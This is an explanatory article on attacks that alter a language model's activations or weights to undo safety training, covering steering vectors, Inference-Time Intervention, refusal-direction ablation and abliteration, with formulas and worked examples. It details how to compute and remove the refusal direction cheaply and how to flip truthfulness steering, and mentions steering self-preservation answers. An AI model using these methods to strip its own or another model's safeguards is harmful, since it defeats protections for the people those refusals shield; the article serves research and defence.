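# Attacks on a language model's activations at inference time, and how they differ from fine-tuning attacks

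## Weights, activations and who can change them

A large language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Before releasing one, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. This safety training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that stay the same for every input. An attacker can undo its effect in two broad ways. The first is to change the weights, typically by training the model again on examples in which it complies. The second is to leave the weights alone and, at inference time (while the model runs), change the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the current input and then discards. Researchers have focused mostly on defending against retraining, and a model hardened against retraining may not be any harder to attack through its activations.

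### One forward pass

A forward pass is the calculation that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the pass begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a stored table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this description and puts the vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

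The vector then goes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds something to the stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

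where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream of one token after that layer.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads working in parallel, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head for the token at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

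Here $x_j$ is the residual stream of an earlier token (or of token $i$ itself), $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights, and $a_{ij}$ is a score for how much token $j$ should count. These scores are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every text, although researchers call them "attention weights". The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

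After the last layer, one more stored matrix, the unembedding, converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The embedding table, the matrices inside the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the unembedding are weights, which are stored in a file on disk. The attention scores, the intermediate values in the feed-forward blocks and every state of the residual stream are activations, which exist only while the model runs.

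The residual stream is a convenient place to interfere for two reasons. First, each layer adds its output to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that added information persists unless a later layer removes it. Later layers therefore receive a vector inserted by an outsider just as if an earlier layer had added it. Second, many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence for this "linear representation hypothesis" and finds much better support for the weak version (some concepts are directions) than for the strong one (all are). It also discusses the idea that models represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions. If so, the directions must overlap, and pushing activations along one of them can disturb others.

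### Refusal training and the fine-tuning attack

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one through further training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, and later training can reverse those changes.

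That later round is the fine-tuning attack. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each of the $m$ training examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. The formula specifies the change that makes the target answers as probable as possible. It is usually found by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small shift in each weight would lower the sum and then makes that shift. A company fine-tuning a model for customer service uses polite replies about refunds as targets, while an attacker uses compliant answers to harmful requests.

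Qi and colleagues measured how little fine-tuning an attack needs. They attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune through a programming interface (API). They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. After training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 US cents, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The ten-example run on Llama-2 updated the weights five times.

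Harmless data also did damage, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% (the starting figure differs because the system prompt was different). These results are from 2023, on models that are now outdated, and OpenAI learned of them before publication. But the weakness remains. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and found at least one highly effective attack on every one.

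LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$ as a correction, giving $W' = W + BA$. The thin matrices hold a small fraction of the numbers in $W$, so training them takes fewer resources. Hossain and colleagues name LoRA among the methods that have made tampering more accessible.

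Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered. The judge is normally another language model, and its instructions affect the score. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of three judge models and counted incoherent or looping text as safe. This rule makes sense for activation attacks, because a model whose activations are changed too much can produce nonsense instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues' measure is stricter in another way, because it counts only answers with the worst grade. A 50% success rate may therefore mean different things in two papers, so it is safest to compare results within a single study.

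### Adding a vector to the activations

The basic way to change a model's behaviour without touching its weights is to add a fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is a number that sets the steering strength, and $h'$ is what the next layer receives.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the model must choose between two next words. The first number is the score for "Sure" and the second the score for "Sorry". For some harmful request the stream is $h = (1, 3)$, and softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of $e^3/(e^1 + e^3)$, about 0.88. Now take $v = (1, -1)$ and $\alpha = 2$:

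$$h' = (1, 3) + 2 \times (1, -1) = (3, 1)$$

The probability of "Sorry" falls to about 0.12. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(2, 2)$ and the two words are equally likely. No weight has changed, so if the same request arrives without the addition, "Sorry" is again the more likely word.

The operation is the same in a real model, but the residual stream has thousands of numbers, and none of them is a labelled score for refusing. The addition also tends to happen partway through the model, and many later layers then process the altered vector, so its effect is harder to predict than in the toy example.

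The vector has to come from somewhere. A common recipe, which Aidakhmetov and colleagues set out, is to run the model on texts that show some attribute and on texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \text{mean of } h(x^+) - \text{mean of } h(x^-)$$

If the first group averages $(2.5, 1.5)$ in the toy model and the second averages $(1.5, 2.5)$, the difference is the $(1, -1)$ used above. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists other sources for a direction. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property from the activations. Another is a feature a researcher picks by hand, for instance from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts). A direction can also come from an intervention learned through training.

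### Two separate choices

An attacker chooses whether to change the activations or the weights, and separately whether to find that change by direct calculation or by gradient descent. All four combinations exist. Descriptions of steering often present it as the alternative to training, which makes it easy to overlook that an attacker can also use gradient descent to find a change to the activations.

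| | Calculated directly | Trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| **Change to the activations** | Steering with an averaged vector | ReFT |
| **Change to the weights** | Abliteration | LoRA and full fine-tuning |

ReFT (representation fine-tuning) trains a small intervention on the activations while the weights stay frozen. Abliteration edits the weights with a formula, without any training, to remove the direction that refusal depends on.

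The categories in the grid overlap slightly. Deriving a steering vector from a probe involves some gradient descent, but that training teaches the probe to recognise a property rather than searching for the change that best alters the model's answers, so the vector belongs nearer the left column. The rows are even less distinct. Adding the same $\alpha v$ at the same layer for every token has exactly the same effect as storing a constant term in that layer, so an attacker can often write a steering vector into the weights file without any training. The practical difference is that a change to the weights is stored in the file, whereas a change to the activations needs extra code running beside the model every time.

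A fine-tuning defence is training before release that is meant to keep a model safe after a fine-tuning attack. It targets the lower right cell of the grid, but an attacker who can reach that cell can usually reach the others.

### Three settings

Which cells an attacker can reach depends on who controls the computer that runs the model.

A person who downloads an open-weight model can use all four. Hossain and colleagues describe this access as unrestricted, and they note that once such a model is in circulation its developer has no means of enforcing safeguards on later changes. For this person an attack on the activations opens no door that fine-tuning would leave shut. It may be a cheaper door. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering across many behaviours, concludes that someone with access to the activations need not retrain a model to get past its safety training,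 since simple arithmetic on the residual stream is enough. (The same study found steering unreliable for factual or identity-based constraints, so the ease does not extend to every behaviour.)

The stakes rise as the models people can download become more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months in a finding from October 2026.

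A customer of a hosted service can do much less, and ordinarily only sends and receives text. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (2026) argues for giving customers more control, but still treats direct exposure of a model's internal states as outside the scope of current commercial deployments. Some providers sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The customer then reaches the lower right cell indirectly, by uploading data that the provider trains on, and never sees the weights.

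Hosted steering has been rarer. Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted API of its kind, for models such as Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide, customers could search for features inside the model, edit them and save the resulting variants. Goodfire removed features that it associated with harmful content, filtered inputs and outputs, and asked safety researchers to apply if they wanted to study the removed features. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* announces that the company has deprecated the interface and the API. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes a smaller, current example, Ramp's tool Steer, which lets users push a hosted Gemma 3 27B towards concepts they choose.

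In this kind of service, the customer works in the upper left cell and can use only the directions and strengths that the host allows. A filtered list of directions is safe only if the ones that look harmless are harmless, which needs to be tested experimentally.

A deployer can change anything in the model they run, but installing someone else's steering vector lets a stranger change its activations too. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and distribution platforms, including the control vectors of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The audit found no digital signatures or hash checks that would reveal a swapped or altered file. Add-ons could read and write the residual stream at any layer, and the libraries did not log what an add-on did or flag unusual activations. A stranger's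 vector therefore has the same access to the activations as the deployer, and checking the model's weights will not reveal it, because the vector leaves them unchanged. If someone installs a complete modified model instead, the alteration is already inside the weights file, with no separate component to inspect.

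## Inference-Time Intervention: steering a model towards truthful answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, ITI for short, for making language models more truthful. In the paper's experiments, LLaMA-7B often answered questions falsely even though its activations held enough information to tell true answers from false ones. A simple classifier reading those activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. ITI tries to close this gap by shifting the outputs of a few attention heads while the model writes.

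### From labelled answers to a shift

The labelled data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories. Its questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, were written so that some people would get them wrong because of a common misconception. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. Li and colleagues paired every question with each of its answers, which gave 5,918 pairs marked true or false. They ran each pair through the model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.

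They then trained one linear probe per head, of the form

$$p(x_l^h) = \text{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x_l^h \rangle)$$

Here $x_l^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\theta$ is a list of learned numbers of the same length. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sigmoid function maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the answer is true. Li and colleagues trained each probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, but the best one (for the 18th head in the 14th layer) reached 83.3% accuracy.

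These accuracies rank the heads, and ITI changes only the top $K$. For LLaMA-7B the authors settled on 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

The method also needs a direction in which to shift each selected head's output. One candidate is the probe's own $\theta$, the direction that best separates true from false. The other is the difference between the head's average output on true answers and its average on false ones, which is how an ordinary steering vector is computed. The second worked better. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes the model to write truthful text. The final method therefore uses gradient descent only to train the probes that rank the heads, and computes the shift from averages.

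While the model generates an answer, ITI shifts the output of each selected head:

$$\tilde{x}_l^h = x_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

- $\tilde{x}_l^h$ is the shifted output of head $h$ in layer $l$.
- $\theta_l^h$ is now the chosen direction for that head, and is zero for every head outside the top $K$.
- $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.
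- $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

The rest of the attention step works as usual. A weight matrix $Q_l^h$ maps each head's vector to the full length of the residual stream, and the layer adds the results to the incoming stream $x_l$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\,\tilde{x}_l^h$$

The formula leaves out the feed-forward block, which ITI does not change. The factor $\sigma_l^h$ scales the shift to each head, because some heads produce much larger numbers than others. If the activations of one head have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction and those of another have 2, then $\alpha = 15$ moves the first by 3 and the second by 30, which is fifteen standard deviations in both cases. ITI repeats the shift for every token the model generates.

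Nothing in the shift depends on the question, so anyone can store it in the weights file, as with any constant addition. Li and colleagues give the bias, or constant term, to store in layer $l$:

$$b_l = \sum_{h} Q_l^h\,(\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h)$$

Li et al., who named inference-time intervention, also described how to carry it out as a weight edit and published a version of Llama 2 edited in this way.

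### What it did on TruthfulQA

The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative. Without the second factor, a model could score perfectly by declining to answer every question. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. Li and colleagues checked some answers by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

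ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna, another LLaMA descendant. The paper's abstract reports the Alpaca figures as "truthfulness", but they are the combined score. Each test used half of the questions to find the directions and the other half to measure the effect, then swapped the halves.

The method also worked with much less data. With 5% of the questions, about 40, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while fine-tuning the whole model on the same share reached only 36.1%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better than ITI, reaching 49.5% without access to the activations. Combining it with ITI gave 51.4%.

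In a separate comparison, even a shift of twenty standard deviations along a random direction raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%. This is good evidence that the difference of averages carries information about truth, and that the gain does not come from disturbing the model in general. The choice of heads also mattered, since shifting all of them gave only 35.4% at the best strength.

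As $\alpha$ rises, the score climbs and then falls. A strongly steered model gives more true answers partly because it more often replies "I have no comment", which the prompt in these tests already told it to do unless it was completely certain. With steering, Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but dividing the combined score by that share implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues give no theoretical rule for the best strength and leave the choice to the user.

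Individual answers also vary in ways the averages don't show. When asked about smashing a mirror, the unsteered model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the steered model answered that the pieces will break. When asked where it never stops raining, the model changed its answer from the rain forest to the desert, which is still wrong.

The TruthfulQA directions, applied unchanged, also improved accuracy on three other sets of questions. It rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The gains are modest, but they make it less likely that the directions capture only quirks of TruthfulQA.

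### The formula does not fix the behaviour

Kenneth Li described the work as a first exploration of how to give language models an aligned target, in an Alignment Forum post also titled *Inference-Time Intervention*. Only the labels in the data tie the method to that purpose. An attacker can swap "true" and "false" in the data, which reverses every $\theta_l^h$, so that the same formula pushes the model towards falsehood. Making $\alpha$ negative has the same effect.

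For comparison, "Inference-Time Intervention" also tested a technique that finds a direction without labels. It was equally likely to return the truthful direction or its opposite, so the researchers still needed labels to determine which way to shift the activations.

Whoever applies ITI can choose which behaviour to steer, as well as the sign of the shift. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the ITI formula to Llama3 8B with several other kinds of labelled data. When the model was given left-leaning opinions, ITI raised the rate at which it turned them into right-leaning ones from 12.0% to 36.6%. In a game about dividing money with a stranger, ITI could make the model's choices more competitive or more concerned with the total welfare of both players, depending on the examples. With examples of safe and unsafe replies, it raised the share of safe answers to toxic prompts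 from 74.0% to 79.1%.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, directly tested the effect of the vector's sign, although they shifted whole layers instead of single heads. On questions about self-preservation, Llama2-7B-Chat gave the self-preserving answers an average probability of 0.534. Adding the vector raised this to 0.618, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.322.

### How reliably it works

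The original results come from LLaMA-7B and its descendants, which are now old. Later researchers have rerun ITI on other models, usually as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to optimize it. The table gives the combined score (true × informative) for the original experiments and two reruns.

| Study | Model | Judge | Without ITI | With ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Alpaca | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 32.5% | 65.1% |
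| Wang and colleagues | Gemma2 2B | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 27.9% | 46.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma2 9B | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama2 7B | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 56.7% | 50.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama2 7B | GPT-5 mini | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 17.2% | 14.8% |

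ITI had opposite effects in the two reruns on both models they share. Wang and colleagues saw a gain on Qwen2.5 and a loss on Llama 2, while Zhan and colleagues saw the reverse. Even without steering, Llama 2 was truthful 93.7% of the time in the first study and 33.3% in the second. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 as its judge, put the same model at 56.4% and found that ITI added only about one point. These figures evidently depend heavily on the judge and the prompt.

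Wang and colleagues blame the loss on Llama 2 on a rise in refusals, but their own figures show that refusals fell with ITI, from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. The drop in the combined score is also no larger than the variation between their test splits, so it may be partly noise.

Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, because the researcher only checks whether the model gives the true answer the highest probability. Zhan and colleagues found that ITI raised the score of Llama2-7B-Chat from 28.5% to 32.8% but lowered that of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2% to 24.5%. They suspect the drop comes from grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. But Wang and colleagues got a gain on the same model, so grouped-query attention can't be the full explanation. Tuning may explain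 some of the difference, since Wang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of heads separately for each model. ITI helps only within a narrow range of strengths. When Zhan and colleagues varied the strength on Llama2-7B-Chat, the score peaked at 35.2%, and tripling the strength from there brought it down to 21.9%, well below the unsteered model.

*DISCO* (2025) reports that TruthfulQA's creators have removed outdated questions, leaving 791, and now recommend a simpler test in which each question has one true and one false option. The multiple-choice figures above use the older version.

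Studies of related steering methods find similarly uneven results. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods, not including ITI, on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve and some got worse. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) added averaged vectors to the residual stream of Llama2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours. The average effect was in the intended direction, but the effect was in the opposite direction for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

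This unevenness is a bigger problem for a developer, who wants steering to help on every question, than for an attacker, who can try several steering strengths and keep the answer that works.

Braun and colleagues also found a way to predict which behaviours will respond well to steering. For each training example, they took the difference between the activations for the two opposite answers. Steering was stronger and failed less often when these differences pointed in similar directions. When the directions varied widely, the average difference represented individual examples poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested whether variation in the lengths of these differences could explain the results instead, and found that the lengths varied about as much for behaviours that steered well as for those that did not.

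Truthfulness seems to be an intermediate case. Li and colleagues found that true and false answers overlapped heavily even in a good attention head, and that a second probe, restricted to directions at right angles to the first, still beat chance. A single direction therefore captures only part of what the model represents about truth. Wang and colleagues built their rival method on this point. It sorts activations into clusters and picks a direction for each input, and it beat ITI on average across the six models they tested.

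### How specifically it works

Even when steering has its intended effect, it can change other things. Li and colleagues accepted from the start that shifting the activations along any direction will distort other information in them, and that the model's complexity makes a surgical intervention impossible.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turned the problem into a formula. If $h$ is the original activation, $x$ the steered one and $f$ the direction of some unrelated feature, the collateral damage is the average over all such features of

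$$\left( f^\top (x - h) \right)^2$$

The expression inside the brackets measures how far the shift moves the activation along $f$. If the shift is $(3, 0)$, the activation does not move along a feature at right angles to it, $(0, 1)$, but moves by 1.5 along one at 60 degrees, roughly $(0.5, 0.87)$. Since a model's features overlap, some damage is hard to avoid. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy was lower when collateral damage was higher on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, simple vector addition had a steering success rate of 30–40% but reduced benchmark performance by 10–20%.

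Benchmarks of general ability can miss damage to behaviours closely related to the one being steered. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) therefore separate three questions: whether the model keeps its general abilities, whether it keeps those related behaviours, and whether it still keeps them when given unusual or hostile inputs. They say the original ITI paper covered only part of the first question, by checking that the model's text stayed coherent.

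They applied all three to a problem close to truthfulness. A model given a document sometimes ignores it and answers from memory, so they steered models to follow the document when the two conflict. The steering worked, and the models stayed fluent and could still answer from memory when there was no document. But the steered models were more likely to be misled by irrelevant, distracting text. Steering meant to reduce needless refusals also passed the ordinary checks but made the models easier to jailbreak.

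## Removing the refusal direction, in the activations or in the weights

In Goyal and Daumé's tests, steering meant for something else made models easier to jailbreak. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed refusal deliberately in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they found one direction in the residual stream on which refusal depended. Removing that direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They could also remove it from the weights with a formula, without any training, and the edited model produced the same outputs as the original model with the activation intervention.

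### Finding the direction

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each one, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the few tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply. By that point the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. At each layer and each of these positions they computed

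$$r = \text{mean of } h(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean of } h(\text{harmless})$$

This is the same difference of averages that produces an ordinary steering vector. It yields one candidate for every combination of layer and position, so the researchers compared the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept one per model. Removing the chosen direction had to suppress refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. They ignored candidates from the last layers, where a direction might only block the word "I", which begins many refusals. The refusal direction is the chosen candidate scaled to length 1.

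The refusal direction is named for its effect, but what it represents is less certain. Arditi and colleagues accept that it may represent something like harm or danger, since it comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the activations still represented the request as harmful.

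Safety training seems to build on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that is already present in the model. In four models that Arditi and colleagues checked, even before chat training, activations lined up with the refusal direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones.

### Ablation

Refusal ablation removes the component of the activations along the refusal direction:

$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$$

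The dot product $r \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and $h = (2, 1)$. Then

$$r \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new vector has no component along $r$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. The component perpendicular to $r$ is unchanged.

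Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at every token and after every attention and feed-forward block, because otherwise a later block could add it back.

They also tried plain steering, which subtracts the unscaled difference of averages at one layer. For $h = (2, 1)$, subtracting a fixed $2r$ has the same effect as ablation. But suppose a harmless request produces $h = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. Ablation leaves this vector unchanged, while the fixed subtraction moves it to $(-0.4, -2.2)$, well outside the range the model normally produces. On Llama-3 8B Instruct, both methods cut refusals to 1%, but subtraction did more damage to the model's ability to predict its own harmless answers, consistent with this example. The prediction error rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

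### What it did to refusal and to general ability

The main test used 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, marks as safe. Ablation lowered Llama-3 8B Instruct's refusal score from 95% to 1% and its safety score from 97% to 15%. The scores can differ because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained why it is round.

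Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate on Llama-2 models depended on the system prompt. With the default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 4.4% on Llama-2 70B. Without it, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. Qwen 7B's rate barely changed, from 79.2% with its own system prompt to 74.8% without one. It was 75.5% with the Llama-2 prompt, so the prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so the rates without it matter more for these models.

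On standard tests of general ability other than TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. Llama-3 70B, for instance, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest drop was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

TruthfulQA was the exception, where scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, and on these a model trained to refuse also tends to correct the questioner. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version listed possible motives for the lie. So ablation removes some pushback along with refusal, and the safety scores do not measure this.

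For comparison, Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with LoRA on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Refusals fell to 0% and the safety score to 8%, slightly lower than with ablation. But fine-tuning required collecting harmful answers, while ablation needs only the requests. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for their attack costs less than five US dollars for a model with 70 billion weights.

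Prompt attacks can also suppress the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, adding a particular nonsense string to harmful requests reduced the activations' component along this direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. The researchers tested only one adversarial string on one model, so the result suggests how such jailbreaks may work but doesn't establish a general explanation.

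### The same change as a weight edit

Editing the weights gives the same result as ablation without any extra code beside the model.

Write every vector as a column. A weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream then has one row for each number in the stream, and it turns its input $t$ into an update $Wt$. (The attention formula from Ferrando and colleagues, quoted earlier, writes vectors as rows. In that convention the edit below becomes $W - (Wr)r^\top$.) The edit is

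$$W' = W - r\,(r^\top W)$$

where $r^\top$ is $r$ written as a row. It applies the ablation formula to each column of $W$. Multiplying by $r^\top$ shows that the edited matrix can't write along $r$, whatever its input:

$$r^\top W' t = r^\top W t - (r^\top r)(r^\top W t) = 0$$

The last step uses $r^\top r = 1$.

The matrices that write to the stream are the output matrices of the attention blocks, the second matrix of each feed-forward block, the embedding matrix, and the table of position vectors in models that have one. Any bias $b$ that a block adds needs the same edit, $b' = b - r(r^\top b)$. If the embedding matrix were left unedited, the stream would start with some component along $r$, and the edited blocks could not cancel it because they could not write in that direction.

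It remains to show that the edited model matches the ablated one at every step. Suppose that just before some block both models have the same stream $x$, with nothing along $r$. The block receives the same input in both, so it computes the same $t$. The ablated model adds $Wt$ and then removes the component along $r$:

$$x + Wt - r\,r^\top(x + Wt) = x + Wt - r\,(r^\top W)\,t = x + W't$$

The term $r\,r^\top x$ disappears because $x$ has no component along $r$. The edited model computes the right-hand side. Both models start from the same edited embeddings, and the same argument applies to every block, so they give the same probabilities for the next word.

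Suppose $W$ has columns $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the component along $r$ turns the first column into $(0.8, -0.6)$, as before. The second column has a component of 3 along $r$, so it becomes $(1, 3) - (1.8, 2.4) = (-0.8, 0.6)$. For the input $t = (2, 1)$, the original matrix outputs $(5, 5)$, and ablation changes this to $(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The edited matrix gives the same result directly, since $2 \times (0.8, -0.6) + (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$.

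This edit is abliteration, an example of a closed-form weight edit (one calculated directly).

In practice the match is often only approximate. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested several versions of abliteration that leave the embedding matrix unedited and vary the strength of the edit from layer to layer. The derivation also fails for some architectures. Young notes that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 normalise each block's output and then multiply each entry by its own stored factor before adding the result to the stream. If an edited block produces $(0.8, -0.6)$ after normalisation and the factors are 1 and 2, the stream receives $(0.8, -1.2)$, which has a component of $-0.48$ along $r$. Ablating the activations avoids this problem because it acts on the stream itself.

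### A constant vector is a bias

The equivalence for steering, which Li and colleagues used to store ITI in the weights, is simpler. Suppose someone adds the same vector $c$ to the stream after a feed-forward block, for every token of every input. If the block normally adds $Wt + b$, the new stream is

$$x + Wt + b + c = x + Wt + (b + c)$$

Replacing the stored bias $b$ with $b + c$ therefore has exactly the same effect. Arditi and colleagues point this out for their subtraction method, where $c = -r$ and $r$ keeps its original length.

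Many models have no such bias to edit. An attacker can add one, but the file then contains a term the standard design lacks, and the program that runs the model must support it. Abliteration doesn't need this support because it only changes numbers in matrices the model already has.

### Where the two threats meet

Some activation interventions thus produce the same output as a weight edit for every input, apart from rounding, so someone who sees only the replies can't tell which was used. The boundary between attacks on activations and attacks on weights is not sharp, at least for changes that apply throughout the model and on every input.

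The abliteration edit above is also a rank-one LoRA correction $BA$, with $B = -r$ and $A = r^\top W$, so fine-tuning with LoRA could in principle produce the same edit in any matrix it adjusts. A defence that prevents gradient descent from finding the abliterated weights does not stop an attacker from calculating them from two averages. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used abliteration to break fine-tuning defences, and then trained models to resist it.

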